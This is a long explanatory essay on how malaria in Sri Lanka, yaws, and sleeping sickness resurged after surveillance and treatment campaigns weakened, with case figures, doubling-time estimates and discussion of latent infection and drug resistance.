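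Surveillance then failed in the laboratory, according to Abeyaratne, who lived opposite the building where microscopists examined the blood slides. The microscopists were in a dispute with the Anti-Malaria Campaign and deliberately worked slowly, which created a backlog of about three months. The health department was therefore using out-of-date figures, and Abeyaratne recalls that its only response was a circular ordering hospitals to transfer all fever patients to provincial centres. This is one person's memory after 30 years, and the other histories don't mention the dispute. Cases were doubling roughly every six weeks at the time, so if the account is right, the department was facing about four times as much malaria as its figures showed.

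The government was less able to respond than in 1955 because it had disbanded many of its spray teams and cut the budget. Richard Feachem, a global health specialist quoted in UCSF's *Sri Lanka Celebrates Two Years Without Malaria* (2014), attributes these cuts to the small number of remaining cases and to competing development and health priorities. International money was also running out. According to *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* (Nasir, Amarasekara and colleagues, 2020), the island's malaria funding came mainly from the global eradication programme, which ended in 1969, the peak year of the epidemic.

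### How fast the cases grew

The table shows the reported cases for each period and the doubling time since the previous period. The 1967 figure covers three months, so its 800 cases are converted to a yearly rate of 3,200 for comparison with full years.

| Period | Reported cases | Doubling time since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 17 | |
| 1964 | 150 | 4 months |
| July–September 1967 | 800 | 8 to 9 months |
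| 1968 | 440,644 | 6 weeks |
| 1969 | about 538,000 | 3.5 years |

Wijesundere and Ramasamy describe 1965 and 1966 only as the start of a gradual increase. From 1964 to 1969, cases multiplied about 3,600-fold, doubling on average every five months. The doubling time is almost the same when calculated from the 17 cases of 1963.

That average covers three different periods. For three years after 1964 growth was slow, possibly because the campaign was still spraying wherever it noticed new cases. Cases doubled every eight to nine months, which corresponds to a controlled reproduction number (Rc) of about 1.2 with the 60-day generation time used earlier. Then, within a year, the doubling time fell to six weeks, giving an Rc of about 2.5. The six-week figure is rough because it assumes that the cases of 1968 were centred on the middle of the year. By 1969 the epidemic had almost stopped growing.

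An Rc of 1.2 is easy to overlook. The campaign found 150 cases in 1964 and only 800 in one quarter of 1967, in a country that used to have millions of cases. An official could have called that a nuisance, and case counts alone wouldn't have shown that drought and migration were about to double Rc.

Better case finding could account for some of the reported growth. If clinics recorded one infection in 50 in 1964, when few doctors expected malaria, and one in five in 1969, when everybody was looking for it, real infections would have grown only 360-fold, with a doubling time of seven months instead of five. If overwhelmed clinics instead recorded a third as large a share of infections in 1969 as in 1964, the doubling time would have been about four and a half months. Even a tenfold change in case finding changes the doubling time only modestly, because reported cases grew 3,600-fold.

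Excluding the 11 imported cases of 1963 has a smaller effect. Starting from the six local cases shortens the average doubling time from 4.8 months to 4.4. But imported infections can also start new chains of transmission, so 17 is the better starting point.

### Half a million or one and a half million

Some histories put the epidemic at about 500,000 cases and others at 1.5 million, partly because the figures cover different years. The lower figure comes from the 538,000 cases that laboratories and clinics reported in 1969 alone. The higher one is an estimate for 1967 and 1968, before the peak year.

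The rest of the difference comes from unconfirmed cases. About 445,000 cases were reported in 1967 and 1968, nearly all of them in 1968. If 1.5 million people fell ill, clinics recorded about three in ten. That is plausible for an epidemic in villages far from a clinic, with blood slides waiting months for a microscopist. Many patients would have taken chloroquine for a fever without having a blood test.

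If clinics missed the same proportion of cases in 1969, there were about 1.8 million that year. The epidemic covered nearly three-fifths of the country, an area with a little over five million inhabitants, so this would mean more than one attack for every three people at risk. That is not far from the 413 per 1,000 that Sri Lanka reported in 1946, although that figure covers the whole island and leaves out unreported cases. By these estimates, malaria had returned most of the way to its old level within six years but had not exceeded it.

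Far fewer people died than in 1934–35. Wijesundere and Ramasamy give five deaths for 1969, and Wisden and colleagues give 58 for the whole epidemic. Government clinics gave out free chloroquine, which had not been available in the 1930s, and almost all the infections were vivax malaria, which seldom kills. In 1934–35, up to 43% had been the more dangerous falciparum.

### Why vivax malaria is hard to finish off

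A mosquito bite injects malaria parasites that travel to the liver, multiply there and then move into the blood, where they cause fever. In falciparum malaria all the parasites leave the liver within a few weeks, but in vivax malaria some stay there in a dormant form. These become active weeks, months or occasionally years later and cause a new attack, called a relapse. The patient can then infect mosquitoes again without another infectious bite.

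Dormant parasites undermine surveillance in two ways. Someone who carries only dormant parasites has a negative blood slide, so a programme can test everyone in a village and miss the infection. Ordinary treatment is also incomplete, because chloroquine clears parasites from the blood but leaves the dormant ones alive, and the patient goes home feeling cured.

Relapses can also raise Rc above 1 even where clinics treat every attack. Suppose fast treatment reduces the number of people each attack infects to 0.6, so that a falciparum outbreak would die out. If every vivax patient relapses once, each infection produces two attacks and 1.2 new infections, so a vivax outbreak would grow.

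Killing the dormant parasites requires another drug, primaquine. In the 1950s Sri Lankan patients with vivax malaria took 15 mg a day for 14 days. During the resurgence the health service cut the course to five days, which at the same daily dose reduced the total from 210 mg to 75 mg. WHO's case study suggests that relapses after this shorter treatment probably caused the later peaks in the epidemic. Nobody seems to have recorded why the health service shortened the course. But a 14-day course is hard to complete, especially since patients feel better after a few days, and the clinics suddenly had hundreds of thousands of patients.

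If the WHO suggestion is right, the 1969 total includes many people who caught malaria in 1968 and fell ill again. New infections may already have been falling when reported cases peaked. Mosquito control can't prevent these relapses, because the parasites are already in people's livers.

Relapses are less likely to have started the epidemic. WHO's planners thought that vivax infections would die out within two to two and a half years once transmission stopped, and the attack phase in the dry zone had lasted about five years. Few people who caught malaria before 1958 could still have been relapsing in 1967. The parasite must have kept spreading between people in places the campaign didn't reach, or travellers must have brought it back. Wisden and colleagues think there was a previously unknown reservoir in the population. Their claim that *P. vivax* had played a negligible part in earlier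 epidemics can't be right, because Wijesundere and Ramasamy report that it caused more than half the infections in 1934–35.

### Were resistant mosquitoes to blame?

DDT resistance is the main rival explanation for the resurgence. Nasir and colleagues write that when the spray teams came back, resistance was so common that DDT no longer worked. If resistance had also caused the original rise, Sri Lanka would have lost control of malaria even if it had kept every team at work, so the withdrawal of spraying would matter much less.

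The dates don't support the claim that DDT resistance caused the resurgence. The campaign tested mosquitoes for resistance, and its 1967 and 1968 reports described DDT as effective. Four centres reported varying degrees of resistance at the start of 1969, and the campaign confirmed it officially later that year. By then Sri Lanka had already had 440,644 cases in a single year. Resistance couldn't have mattered much before then anyway, because resistant mosquitoes have no advantage where walls haven't been sprayed.

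The tests may have missed some early resistance. Staff could test only the mosquitoes they caught at a limited number of sites, and mosquito monitoring had weakened along with the rest of the programme, according to the WHO case study. A few resistant mosquitoes may well have been present in 1967. But they would have had to be common in most of the places where malaria was rising to explain a resurgence across three-fifths of the country, and the reports of partial resistance from four centres in 1969 suggest that they weren't.

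Nasir and colleagues say that the government stopped spraying partly to prevent resistance from developing. This was sensible in principle.

Resistance became a serious problem after 1969, but DDT remained useful for a time. WHO credits better surveillance and the return of DDT with containing the epidemic, and Zubair and colleagues report that cases fell markedly before rising again to about 400,000 in 1975. Wisden and colleagues attribute that second rise to the spread of resistant mosquitoes. So withdrawal let malaria return, and resistance then made it much harder to get rid of. Herath, Jayawardena and colleagues (1988) report in *DDT resistance in Anopheles culicifacies Giles and A. subpictus Grassi* that the share of resistant *A. culicifacies* stayed about the same for seven years after the campaign stopped using DDT in 1975, then began to decline slowly.

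Old mosquito specimens might have shown when resistance first appeared, but nobody kept any. Karunaweera and colleagues write that "very little documentation from this era remains" and that no parasites survive for analysis. They consider the exact reason for the programme's failure unclear. Modern histories rely on a few administration reports from the campaign and on later reviews and recollections. *An epidemiological analysis of the malaria epidemic in Ceylon* (Wickremasinghe, 1969), an important contemporary document by the campaign's superintendent, survives among the papers of the malariologist Leonard Bruce-Chwatt at the Wellcome Collection in London.

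Because the record is thin, the histories differ on basic facts such as the year spraying stopped. They also differ on the share of infections that were vivax, which is 99.9% in the WHO case study and 90% in Wijesundere and Ramasamy. The broad sequence is secure, because all the accounts agree that spraying ended before cases rose and that resistance was discovered after the rise. How much each of the other causes contributed is mostly a matter of judgement, since nobody can now measure how many infections the jungle villages had in 1963 or how long slides went unexamined.

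### The long recovery

Sri Lanka gave up on eradication and returned to open-ended control in 1972. It also needed a new insecticide, so the campaign began using malathion, which is chemically unrelated to DDT, in the worst-affected areas and extended it to the whole country in 1977. Reported cases fell by 82%, from 390,943 in 1975 to 71,176 in 1978.

Malathion had drawbacks that DDT didn't. It smelled bad, and many householders refused to have it on their walls. Thieves took it from the stores to use on crops, and in 1986 a fire at the main storage plant destroyed much of the imported supply. Malaria had already begun to rise again by then, and the campaign recorded 275,000 cases between 1982 and 1984. The campaign at first suspected that mosquitoes had become resistant to malathion too, but after investigating, it put more blame on poor spraying and low rainfall.

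At the same time the government was damming the Mahaweli, the country's longest river, to irrigate the dry zone. About a million settlers moved there from malaria-free parts of the island, and mosquitoes bred in new pools of slow water below the dams. In 1987 the country reported 687,599 cases, more than in 1969. This epidemic was also more dangerous because falciparum malaria made up 27% of cases, compared with 2.5% three years earlier, and laboratories had found the first chloroquine-resistant falciparum parasites in 1984. In Polonnaruwa, a district at the centre of the irrigation scheme, falciparum cases rose from 13 in 1972 to 12,554 in 1987.

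These problems had little to do with the decision to stop spraying in 1963. But if Sri Lanka had eliminated malaria in the 1960s, the settlers would have moved into a dry zone with few or no parasites, and chloroquine resistance would have mattered only for imported cases. Malaria control at times took up to two-thirds of the public health budget.

The civil war between the government and Tamil separatists, from 1983 to 2009, made malaria control even harder. It damaged clinics and displaced many people in the north and east, where malaria was worst. Reported cases rose from 142,294 in 1995 to 264,549 in 1999, and annual deaths from 14 in 1990 to 115 in 1998.

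Cases then fell steeply. In 1996 the campaign had stopped spraying everywhere and concentrated on high-risk areas, rotating newer insecticides to make mosquitoes less likely to become resistant. It sent mobile clinics to test people in their villages and, from 2004, distributed long-lasting insecticide-treated nets. Abeyasinghe and colleagues found that the campaign kept up both mosquito control and surveillance in the conflict districts, often with better coverage than elsewhere. By 2005 there were 1,640 cases. The number had halved about every ten months since 1999, compared with doubling about every five months during the rise in the 1960s.

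The last stage was largely a fight against relapses among soldiers. Between 2008 and 2011, soldiers made up 66 to 88% of all malaria cases, most of them in camps near forests. More than half of the army's cases in 2009 and 2010 were relapses, according to the University of Kelaniya's *The elimination of malaria*, and a relapsing soldier was the first case in almost every local outbreak. One cluster of camps around Yala National Park, in the south, had 137 cases between 2009 and 2011 after infected soldiers arrived from the north. The camps stood beside rivers that dried into pools every year, so infected newcomers were living near standing water, much as in the gem fields of 1967.

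This time the campaign knew about it, and staff investigated each case and searched the area around it. Health workers watched patients swallow their primaquine, so courses no longer went unfinished. The country had 124 local cases in 2011, 99 of them in military camps, and 23 in 2012. Doctors found the last local case in October 2012 at an army hospital in Anuradhapura, the district where DDT spraying had begun in 1945.

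## Yaws: the infections that treatment campaigns did not see

Yaws has a hidden stage, similar to the dormant malaria parasites that blood slides could not detect in some Sri Lankan patients. At any moment, most people infected with yaws are probably in this stage. Between 1952 and 1964, WHO and UNICEF led a penicillin campaign that cut the number of cases by an estimated 95%. By the late 1970s, yaws was spreading again in West Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

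### Sores that heal without a cure

The yaws bacterium enters through a cut or graze when a child's skin touches fluid from another child's sore. After about three weeks a lump forms there and crusts over. More sores follow on other parts of the body. The sores itch and hurt, but after three or four months the immune system suppresses them, as Um Boock, Awah and colleagues (2017) explain in *Yaws resurgence in Bankim, Cameroon*.

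Some bacteria survive, and the child has a latent infection, which causes no symptoms but can later become active and infectious. Latency can last five to ten years, according to *Yaws re-emergence and bacterial drug resistance selection after mass administration of azithromycin* (Beale, Noguera-Julian and colleagues, 2020). A child infected at six could relapse at 14 and infect children who were not yet born when it was first infected. Even without a long latent period, patients can be infectious for 12 to 18 months, according to the clinical review *Yaws*. In about 10% of untreated people, the disease eventually destroys bone, cartilage and other tissue.

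Only a blood test can find a latent infection. Laboratories look for two kinds of antibody. One usually persists for life, even after a cure, while the other tends to fade after successful treatment, so a person with both probably has a current infection. Neither test can tell yaws from syphilis. In the southern Philippines, eight of 54 adults tested had both antibodies but no signs of yaws. *Yaws in the Philippines* classed them as having latent yaws, partly because they denied any risk of sexually transmitted infection.

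*Yaws elimination in Ecuador* cites earlier research suggesting that about six latent infections for each active case may be typical where yaws is endemic. If so, even a team that examined everyone's skin without error would find only one infection in seven. In the Solomon Islands, researchers examined 897 children six months after a mass treatment with the antibiotic azithromycin, which was given for the eye disease trachoma but also cures yaws. None had active yaws, but *Impact of Community Mass Treatment with Azithromycin for Trachoma Elimination* reports that blood tests showed current infection in 3.6%, or about 32 children.

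### The campaign of 1952 to 1964

Yaws was once among the most common reasons for seeking treatment in the rural tropics. In 1936 it made up 63% of the infectious disease that government health facilities treated in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, while malaria made up 20%. *Eradication of Yaws* (Asiedu, Fitzpatrick and Jannin, 2014) describes how penicillin changed this. One injection of a long-acting form of the drug could clear a child's face of sores within two weeks, and villagers who saw the results were keen to cooperate.

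WHO and UNICEF supported mass treatment in 46 countries. Teams examined about 300 million people and treated more than 50 million patients and contacts. The estimated number of cases worldwide fell from 50 million to 2.5 million.

These totals are much less certain than they look. In 1950 WHO estimated that 160 million people had yaws, three times the figure it was using by 1955, and in between the campaign had treated far fewer than the 110 million people needed to account for the difference. The higher figure may include latent infections, but Asiedu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The final 2.5 million also covers two related diseases, bejel and pinta, while the 50 million covers yaws alone. Rinaldi (2012), in *Yaws Eradication*, says that the campaign treated 300 million people, but that is the number it examined. He also quotes the historian Nancy Stepan, who blames the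 conflicting figures on inadequate reporting and surveillance in many poor countries.

The estimate of 2.5 million presumably covers only visible disease. With six latent infections for each case, another 15 million people would have been at risk of relapse. The true number might have been lower where teams had treated whole villages, which also cures latent infections, and higher where they had treated only the sick. WHO had given technical help to only 46 of the at least 85 countries that have ever reported yaws.

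Village surveys are better evidence that the treatment worked. In three villages in Nsukka, eastern Nigeria, active yaws fell rapidly within 12 months of mass treatment in 1956. Nobody made comparable measurements worldwide, so the 95% figure is best read as "a very large reduction".

### Cases, contacts or everyone

At first the teams treated only people with sores. This reduced yaws only briefly, according to *Yaws: A Second (and Maybe Last?) Chance for Eradication*, so they also began treating household contacts. In 1955 a conference in Enugu, Nigeria, concluded that success depended on treating every active and latent infection, and that coverage below 90% was inadequate. The campaign used the share of a village with active yaws to decide whom to treat.

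| Share of villagers with active yaws | Who received penicillin |
|---|---|
| More than 10% | Everyone |
| 5 to 10% | Patients, all children under 15 and close contacts |
| Less than 5% | Patients, their households and other close contacts |

The rules saved penicillin and staff time, but they did the least to treat latent infections where yaws was becoming rare. Suppose 40 people in a village of 1,000 have active yaws and 240 have latent infections. With 4% actively infected, the village falls under the third rule, so the team treats the 40 patients and, say, five contacts of each. If latent infections are spread evenly among the other 960 villagers, 50 of the 200 contacts have one, and 190 latent infections remain. Contacts are more likely than other villagers to be infected, but even if half of them were, 140 would remain. In one mathematical model, eradication requires each round of targeted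 treatment to reach more than 65% of latent infections, or at least 157 of the 240 in this village.

Asiedu and colleagues report a general consensus at Enugu in favour of treating everyone, even where fewer than 10% had active yaws. Experience in Indonesia supported this. Teams there treated selectively and resurveyed regularly, and took two to three years to reach a level that mass treatment in Nigeria reached within one year.

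In 1960 WHO's advisers also set conditions for ending mass treatment. In the last survey, teams had to have examined at least 80% of the population and found active yaws in no more than 2% of people and infectious yaws in no more than 0.5%. A team that examined 800 of 1,000 villagers could therefore stop after finding 16 with active yaws, four of them infectious. At the usual ratio of latent to active cases, about 96 of those examined would also have had latent infections, and the team would have known nothing about the other 200 villagers. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the warning about 90% coverage five years earlier.

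### After the teams left

WHO's *Endemic treponematoses* (1981) reports that small pockets of active disease remained in 1970, when the yaws programmes moved from mass treatment to surveillance. Governments gradually dismantled the specialist teams and left the remaining 5% of cases to general clinics, with occasional surveys of schoolchildren. Asiedu and colleagues, who all worked at WHO, call these health services weak and the confidence in them misplaced.

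Passive case detection works particularly badly for yaws. The typical patient is a child in a remote village, with a sore that will heal by itself, so parents have little reason to spend a day walking to a clinic. A nurse who has never seen yaws may mistake it for scabies. Even a correct diagnosis achieves little if nobody goes to the village to treat the child's playmates, or an older brother whose sores healed last year but who may still be infected. Yaws rarely kills, so a clinic that also treats malaria and measles has good reason to give it the lowest priority. Each missed relapse could start a new cluster among children too young to have been treated in the campaign.

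In 1978, after yaws had resurged in three regions, the World Health Assembly asked member states to set up control programmes that emphasised active surveillance, and to report regularly. Several West African countries responded. Ghana began a combined yaws and yellow fever project in 1981 with American, European and UN money. The project reduced yaws for a second time, but the disease returned again. *A Cross-Sectional Study of ‘Yaws’ in Districts of Ghana* reports more than 20,000 clinical cases there in 2010.

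International interest soon faded, despite a symposium in 1984 and three regional meetings over the next two years. From 1990 some countries stopped sending WHO formal reports on yaws. When WHO set up a department for neglected tropical diseases in 2006, it left yaws off the list, and added it only after a meeting in 2007 reviewed reports of rising cases.

A country may stop reporting yaws because it has eliminated the disease or because it has stopped looking for it. The Philippines made no official reports after 1973, but doctors confirmed cases there in 2017. According to *Prospecting for yaws in the Mbaïki Health District* (Piamale, Bohy-Ngombet and colleagues, 2023), the last cases the Central African Republic had reported to WHO were from 2012. The country reported cases again in 2023.

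*Global epidemiology of yaws*, a review of studies published between 1990 and 2014, found active yaws in 0.31 to 14.54% of people in endemic areas and latent yaws in 2.45 to 31.05%. *Mapping the Epidemiology of Yaws in the Solomon Islands* (Marks, Vahi and colleagues, 2015) found signs of active yaws in 5.5% of children aged 5 to 14 in two provinces, and healed sores in another 9.4%. Researchers choose survey sites where they expect to find yaws, so these figures are a poor guide to how common it is in whole countries.

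### Five ways of finding yaws in Bankim

Bankim, a rural health district in Cameroon with about 100,000 inhabitants, offers a rare direct comparison of clinic records and surveys as ways of finding yaws. After the campaigns of the 1950s, officials presumed that the disease survived in Cameroon only among Pygmy groups in the dense forest. Bankim's clinics recorded no cases in the five years before 2012, but a house-to-house survey in 2010 examined 48,962 people and found 29 with yaws.

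The health service then trained clinic staff to recognise the disease and, over the next four years, tried four ways of looking for it outside clinics. Um Boock and colleagues counted 815 suspected cases.

| Method | Effort, 2012–2015 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive detection at clinics | Routine work after training | 60 | 7% |
| Visits to remote communities | 16 communities | 64 | 8% |
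| Public events about Buruli ulcer, then school screening | 44 events | 328 | 40% |
| School screening alone | 28 schools | 253 | 31% |
| House-to-house search | 1,889 households | 110 | 13% |

The public events were about Buruli ulcer, another bacterial skin disease, and staff found yaws cases by accident. Between 400 and 600 people came to a typical event, where chiefs, healers and former patients spoke and staff then examined anyone with a wound. The average number of yaws cases found per event rose from 4.4 in 2013 to 17.5 in 2015, as villagers learned that one free injection would clear their children's sores.

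Clinics did badly even though their staff knew what to look for and outreach workers were urging people to attend. Families told researchers that the sores weren't serious enough for the journey or came and went with the seasons. Many preferred to wait for the next outreach event. In the neighbouring district of Malentouen, where staff had the same training but there was no outreach, clinics reported four cases in four years.

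The methods being compared ran in different villages and years, with different amounts of staff time, so the shares don't measure efficiency. The house-to-house search took seven hospital staff ten days, but it could also reach children who weren't at school, and about a third of the children found with yaws in Bankim were five or younger. The diagnoses were also uncertain. Staff tested blood from 120 of the 815 patients, and one test was positive in 85% of the samples and the other in 77%. Even if a quarter of the outreach cases were something else, clinics would still have found only about one case in ten.

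The timing of a survey also mattered. A 2010 survey found yaws in 0.3% of households, and a 2015 survey found it in about 6%. Um Boock and colleagues point out that the 2010 survey took place in March and April, when many families were working in distant fields, and the 2015 survey in August and November, when more were at home. Some of the difference may be due to real growth or better diagnosis, and the 2015 survey covered far fewer households. But the low 2010 figure came from 48,962 examinations, which would have reassured most officials.

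### One dose of azithromycin on Lihir Island

In 2012 a trial in Papua New Guinea showed that a single oral dose of azithromycin cured yaws as well as a penicillin injection. Tablets are much easier to give to a whole village, so WHO adopted a new plan, the Morges Strategy. Health workers offer everybody in an affected community one dose, whether or not they have sores, and aim to reach more than 90%. They then return every few months to treat remaining patients and their contacts.

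Researchers tested the plan on Lihir, an island in Papua New Guinea with 16,092 inhabitants (Mitjà, Godornes and colleagues, 2018, *Re-emergence of yaws after single mass azithromycin treatment followed by targeted treatment*). In 2013 they treated 13,490 people, or 83.8%, nearly all with azithromycin and a few with penicillin. Teams then visited schools and houses every six months for three and a half years. They swabbed sores and tested the swabs for the DNA of the yaws bacterium, because other bacteria cause similar ulcers. Only 31 of the first 90 swabs contained it.

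| Months after mass treatment | People examined | Active yaws cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 13,490 | 238 | 1.8% |
| 6 | 13,166 | 59 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 13,204 | 19 | 0.1% |
| 18 | 15,977 | 17 | 0.1% |
| 24 | 11,792 | 13 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 14,935 | 31 | 0.2% |
| 36 | 14,765 | 36 | 0.2% |
| 42 | 13,601 | 51 | 0.4% |

The first two case counts are estimates from a sample of swabs. An earlier report, Mitjà, Houinei and colleagues' *Mass treatment with single-dose azithromycin for yaws*, covered only the first year and concluded that the results supported WHO's strategy. But between months 24 and 42 the share of people with active yaws rose 3.4-fold, doubling about every ten months. At that rate it would have returned to its old level in roughly two more years.

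The main cause of the resurgence was probably the 2,602 people who missed the mass treatment. They were 16% of the population but almost half of the later patients. Blood tests before the treatment had suggested that a third of children aged 6 to 15 had latent yaws. If only a tenth of the people who missed treatment had latent yaws, there were 260 latent infections, twenty times the number of active cases at the low point.

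This is indirect evidence, because nobody had tested the absentees' blood at the start. Some may have caught yaws afterwards, and relapse and reinfection are hard to tell apart in any one patient. But the bacteria's genomes also suggest that several undetected infections persisted through the campaign. Beale and colleagues analysed 20 nearly complete genomes from Lihir and found that the most common strain there had at least three separate branches, all still present in the later surveys. One branch differed from the others by five mutations, and the bacterium acquires only about one every four or five years, so the branches must have separated long before 2013. They therefore couldn't all have come from a single missed patient or a single traveller.

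Travellers contributed less. Of the 208 patients with confirmed yaws after the mass treatment, 40 had recently moved to Lihir or visited an affected area. Their true contribution could be somewhat larger, since five of the eleven patients in the biggest branch had recently been off the island.

Blood tests on the youngest children support this. Before treatment, 13.7% of those aged one to five had high antibody levels without symptoms, a sign of recent infection. At 42 months, none of the 68 tested did. That sample is too small to rule out a rate of about 4%, but the result is consistent with older infections relapsing faster than new ones were spreading on the island.

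Yaws came back on Lihir even though teams examined on average 79% of the population every six months, a level of surveillance that few countries could match. The resurgence of the 1970s is usually blamed on governments giving up surveillance too early. Poor surveillance after 1964 would have made it worse, but the infections that the campaign left untreated might have been enough to cause it. In the Philippines, only three of the eight adults with latent yaws clearly lived with a known patient, so treating patients' households would probably have missed most of them. *Finding Yaws among Indigenous People*, which covers other parts of the country, makes the same criticism of targeted treatment.

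### Resistant bacteria

In October 2015 an 11-year-old boy on Lihir had a yaws ulcer. Staff watched him take a full dose of azithromycin, and the ulcer improved within two weeks. But by June 2016 he had new sores, and the bacteria in them had a mutation that stops azithromycin from working.

Four other boys were infected with bacteria that had the same mutation. They were the first boy's brother, two playmates and a school friend who lived 7 km away. Their sores got worse after azithromycin, so doctors gave them penicillin injections, which had cured the first boy.

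Beale and colleagues looked for the mutation in the swab from the boy's first ulcer, reading that stretch of DNA more than 8,000 times, and found nothing above the background error rate. In June almost every copy carried it. They found no trace of it in 31 samples from patients elsewhere on the island. Resistance therefore probably arose once, in or around this boy, and spread through his friends. He may have carried a few resistant bacteria that survived the drug, or caught yaws again while a little of the drug remained in his body.

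*Complete genome sequences of two strains of Treponema pallidum subsp. pertenue* repeats an earlier estimate that the chance of resistance is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per infected patient. Lihir had perhaps a few thousand infected people, so one occurrence there is a little surprising, though it can't establish a rate. Resistance in syphilis is more worrying. In some rich countries 64 to 100% of syphilis bacteria now resist this family of antibiotics, and the mutations seem to do the bacteria no harm, so resistance can persist after doctors stop using the drug. Penicillin is still a reliable alternative. *Advances in the Treatment of Yaws* reports no known resistance to it in yaws after more than 50 years as the standard treatment.

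### Three rounds against one

If the problem is people who miss a mass treatment, an obvious remedy is to repeat it. *A Trial of Three Rounds of Mass Drug Administration with Azithromycin* (John, Beiras and colleagues, 2022) tested this in another part of Papua New Guinea's New Ireland Province. The trial randomly assigned 38 wards, or groups of villages, to two plans. Wards with about 30,000 people in total had one mass treatment followed by two rounds that targeted patients and their contacts. The other wards, with about 26,000 people, had three mass treatments six months apart.

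After 18 months, the prevalence of active yaws had fallen from 0.46% to 0.16% in the wards with one mass treatment, and from 0.43% to 0.04% in those with three. In random samples of children at the end of the study, 6.5% had latent yaws in the one-treatment wards and 3.3% in the three-treatment wards. Three rounds worked better than one, but neither approach eliminated yaws.

Teams reached 75%, 65% and 86% of people in the three rounds. If attendance had been independent between rounds, only about one person in 80 would have missed all three. In practice, the same people probably tend to be away or refuse each time. Infections may also have come from neighbouring wards that had only one mass treatment.

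The three-round plan used 59,852 doses and the other 24,848, or about 500 extra doses for each active case prevented. WHO had bought azithromycin at 17 US cents a tablet, and no dose in the trial exceeded four tablets, so 500 doses would cost at most $340. Asiedu and colleagues estimated that delivering the treatment in the countries then affected would cost about ten times as much as the drug.

The trial is weaker evidence on whether the gain lasts. The three-round wards had received their last mass treatment only six months before the final survey, and the others 18 months before. On Lihir, yaws was still at its lowest two years after treatment. Covid travel restrictions prevented a later survey, so nobody knows whether yaws stayed low. Three patients in the three-round wards also had bacteria resistant to azithromycin. These bacteria had a different mutation from the one on Lihir, so the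 resistance had arisen separately.

### The latest count

At the end of 2024, 16 countries still had endemic yaws and another 82 that once had it needed a new assessment, according to WHO's *Summary of the Global report on neglected tropical diseases 2025* (2026). WHO has certified only India as free of transmission, in 2016. WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* gives 152,164 suspected cases from ten countries in 2024, but laboratories confirmed only 996, because most patients are never tested. Many of the unconfirmed cases may be ulcers with other causes. If a third of the suspected cases were yaws, as among the first swabs on Lihir, there would be about 50,000 true cases, but the share could differ greatly elsewhere.

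It is impossible to say whether yaws is becoming more common. *How to find a forgotten disease like yaws* (Dofitas, 2023) gives 123,866 reported cases for 2021, from 13 countries. The 2024 figure is higher, even though fewer countries reported and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Central African Republic had not yet sent their data. The increase could reflect more yaws or more outreach of the kind that found it in Bankim.

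To check that transmission has stopped, health services have to look for latent infections in people who seem well. *Guidance for conducting and evaluating serological surveys* recommends testing enough people to be confident that fewer than 1% are infected. Even if every test is negative, that takes about 300 randomly chosen people, and more if they come from a few villages. A survey that finds infections above the threshold adds at least two years of testing. Asiedu and colleagues estimated in 2014 that checking the 71 countries whose status was then unknown would cost about $30 million. The number of such countries has since risen to 82.

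## Sleeping sickness: what happened when the mobile screening teams stopped

Sleeping sickness, like yaws, can persist in a person for years without obvious signs, but it usually ends in death. Colonial governments suppressed it by sending teams to examine entire villages. By the mid-1960s, Africa had fewer than 5,000 cases a year, according to WHO Africa's *Human African Trypanosomiasis*. Many countries then cut back or ended the village visits. In 1998, almost 40,000 cases were reported, and an estimated 300,000 more went undiagnosed and untreated.

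### Two diseases with one name

Two subspecies of the parasite *Trypanosoma brucei* cause sleeping sickness. Büscher, Cecchi and colleagues (2017) report in *Human African trypanosomiasis* that the rhodesiense form, found in eastern and southern Africa, reaches the brain within a few weeks and kills within six months. Its main reservoir is wild and domestic animals, so it can disappear from people and come back. In 2024 four travellers caught it in the Zambezi Valley, the first cases linked to the area since 2019 (Wendt, Tobolowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Rhodesiense Human African Trypanosomiasis (Sleeping Sickness) in a Traveler Returning from Zimbabwe*).

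The gambiense form, found in western and central Africa, accounted for 2,733 of the 2,804 cases reported in 2015, and it caused the resurgences in the Congo and South Sudan. It spreads mainly from person to person through tsetse flies. Untreated patients live about three years on average, but doctors have diagnosed the disease three decades after infection. In the first stage, the patient has fevers that come and go, headaches, itching and swollen glands at the back of the neck. A nurse can easily mistake these symptoms for malaria. In the second stage, the parasite enters the brain, and the patient sleeps by day, lies awake at night and may become confused or aggressive.

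Blood samples can also miss the infection because the number of parasites in the blood rises and falls. Antibodies destroy most of the parasites, but a few with a different protein coat survive and multiply until the immune system recognises them as well. Even the best microscope methods detect at most 90% of infections. Only about one tsetse fly in 10,000 carries a mature infection, but a fly feeds every three days and lives for two to three months, so one infected fly can infect several people.

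### Why the teams had to visit villages

Suppose an untreated patient infects 1.5 other people, spread evenly over three years. A team that visits every year and finds 70% of infections each time will catch most patients at the first or second visit, which cuts the average infectious period to about 11 months. Each patient then infects about 0.45 others, and the disease dies out.

If the team stops coming and only half the patients reach a clinic that recognises the disease, on average after 18 months, the average infectious period becomes 27 months. Each patient then infects about 1.1 others, and the disease slowly spreads again. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why clinics can fail to control sleeping sickness even when they treat every patient they recognise.

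Sleeping sickness resurges slowly. If a patient transmits steadily for three years, the generation time is about 18 months. At 1.5 new infections per patient, the number of infections then doubles every two and a half years, compared with 103 days in the earlier malaria example. A government that stops screening may therefore see nothing alarming for a decade.

### How the colonial system worked

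An epidemic between 1896 and 1906 killed an estimated 300,000 people in the Congo Basin and 500,000 around Busoga, in Uganda and Kenya. Colonial governments sent scientific missions in response (Steverding 2008, *The history of African trypanosomiasis*). In Southern Sudan, colonial officials ran the first campaigns like military operations. They closed borders, mapped the tsetse areas and moved whole populations out of the worst of them, usually resettling them along new roads where inspectors could examine everybody.

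The French military surgeon Eugène Jamot developed the mobile screening method that later spread to other colonies. He wanted to clear the parasite from people so that flies could not pick it up from them. A mobile team went to a village, examined as many of the inhabitants as it could, treated those who were infected and came back later. The examiners felt people's necks for swollen glands and checked fluid from the glands for parasites under a microscope.

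Jamot's superiors in Paris opposed the idea for years, and he could not set up his service in Cameroon until 1926. Steverding reports that the share of people infected there fell from 60% in 1919 to between 0.2 and 4.1% in 1930. The first figure is from seven years before the service began, so Jamot's teams can't be credited with the whole decline.

The drugs were dangerous. Atoxyl, an arsenic compound, blinded 22 of 1,622 patients whom the German physician Robert Koch observed on islands in Lake Victoria. Suramin and, later, pentamidine were better treatments for the first stage. For the second stage, doctors still relied on arsenic compounds, first tryparsamide and, from 1949, melarsoprol. An official who ordered a village to attend an examination therefore exposed some of its people to a serious risk of poisoning.

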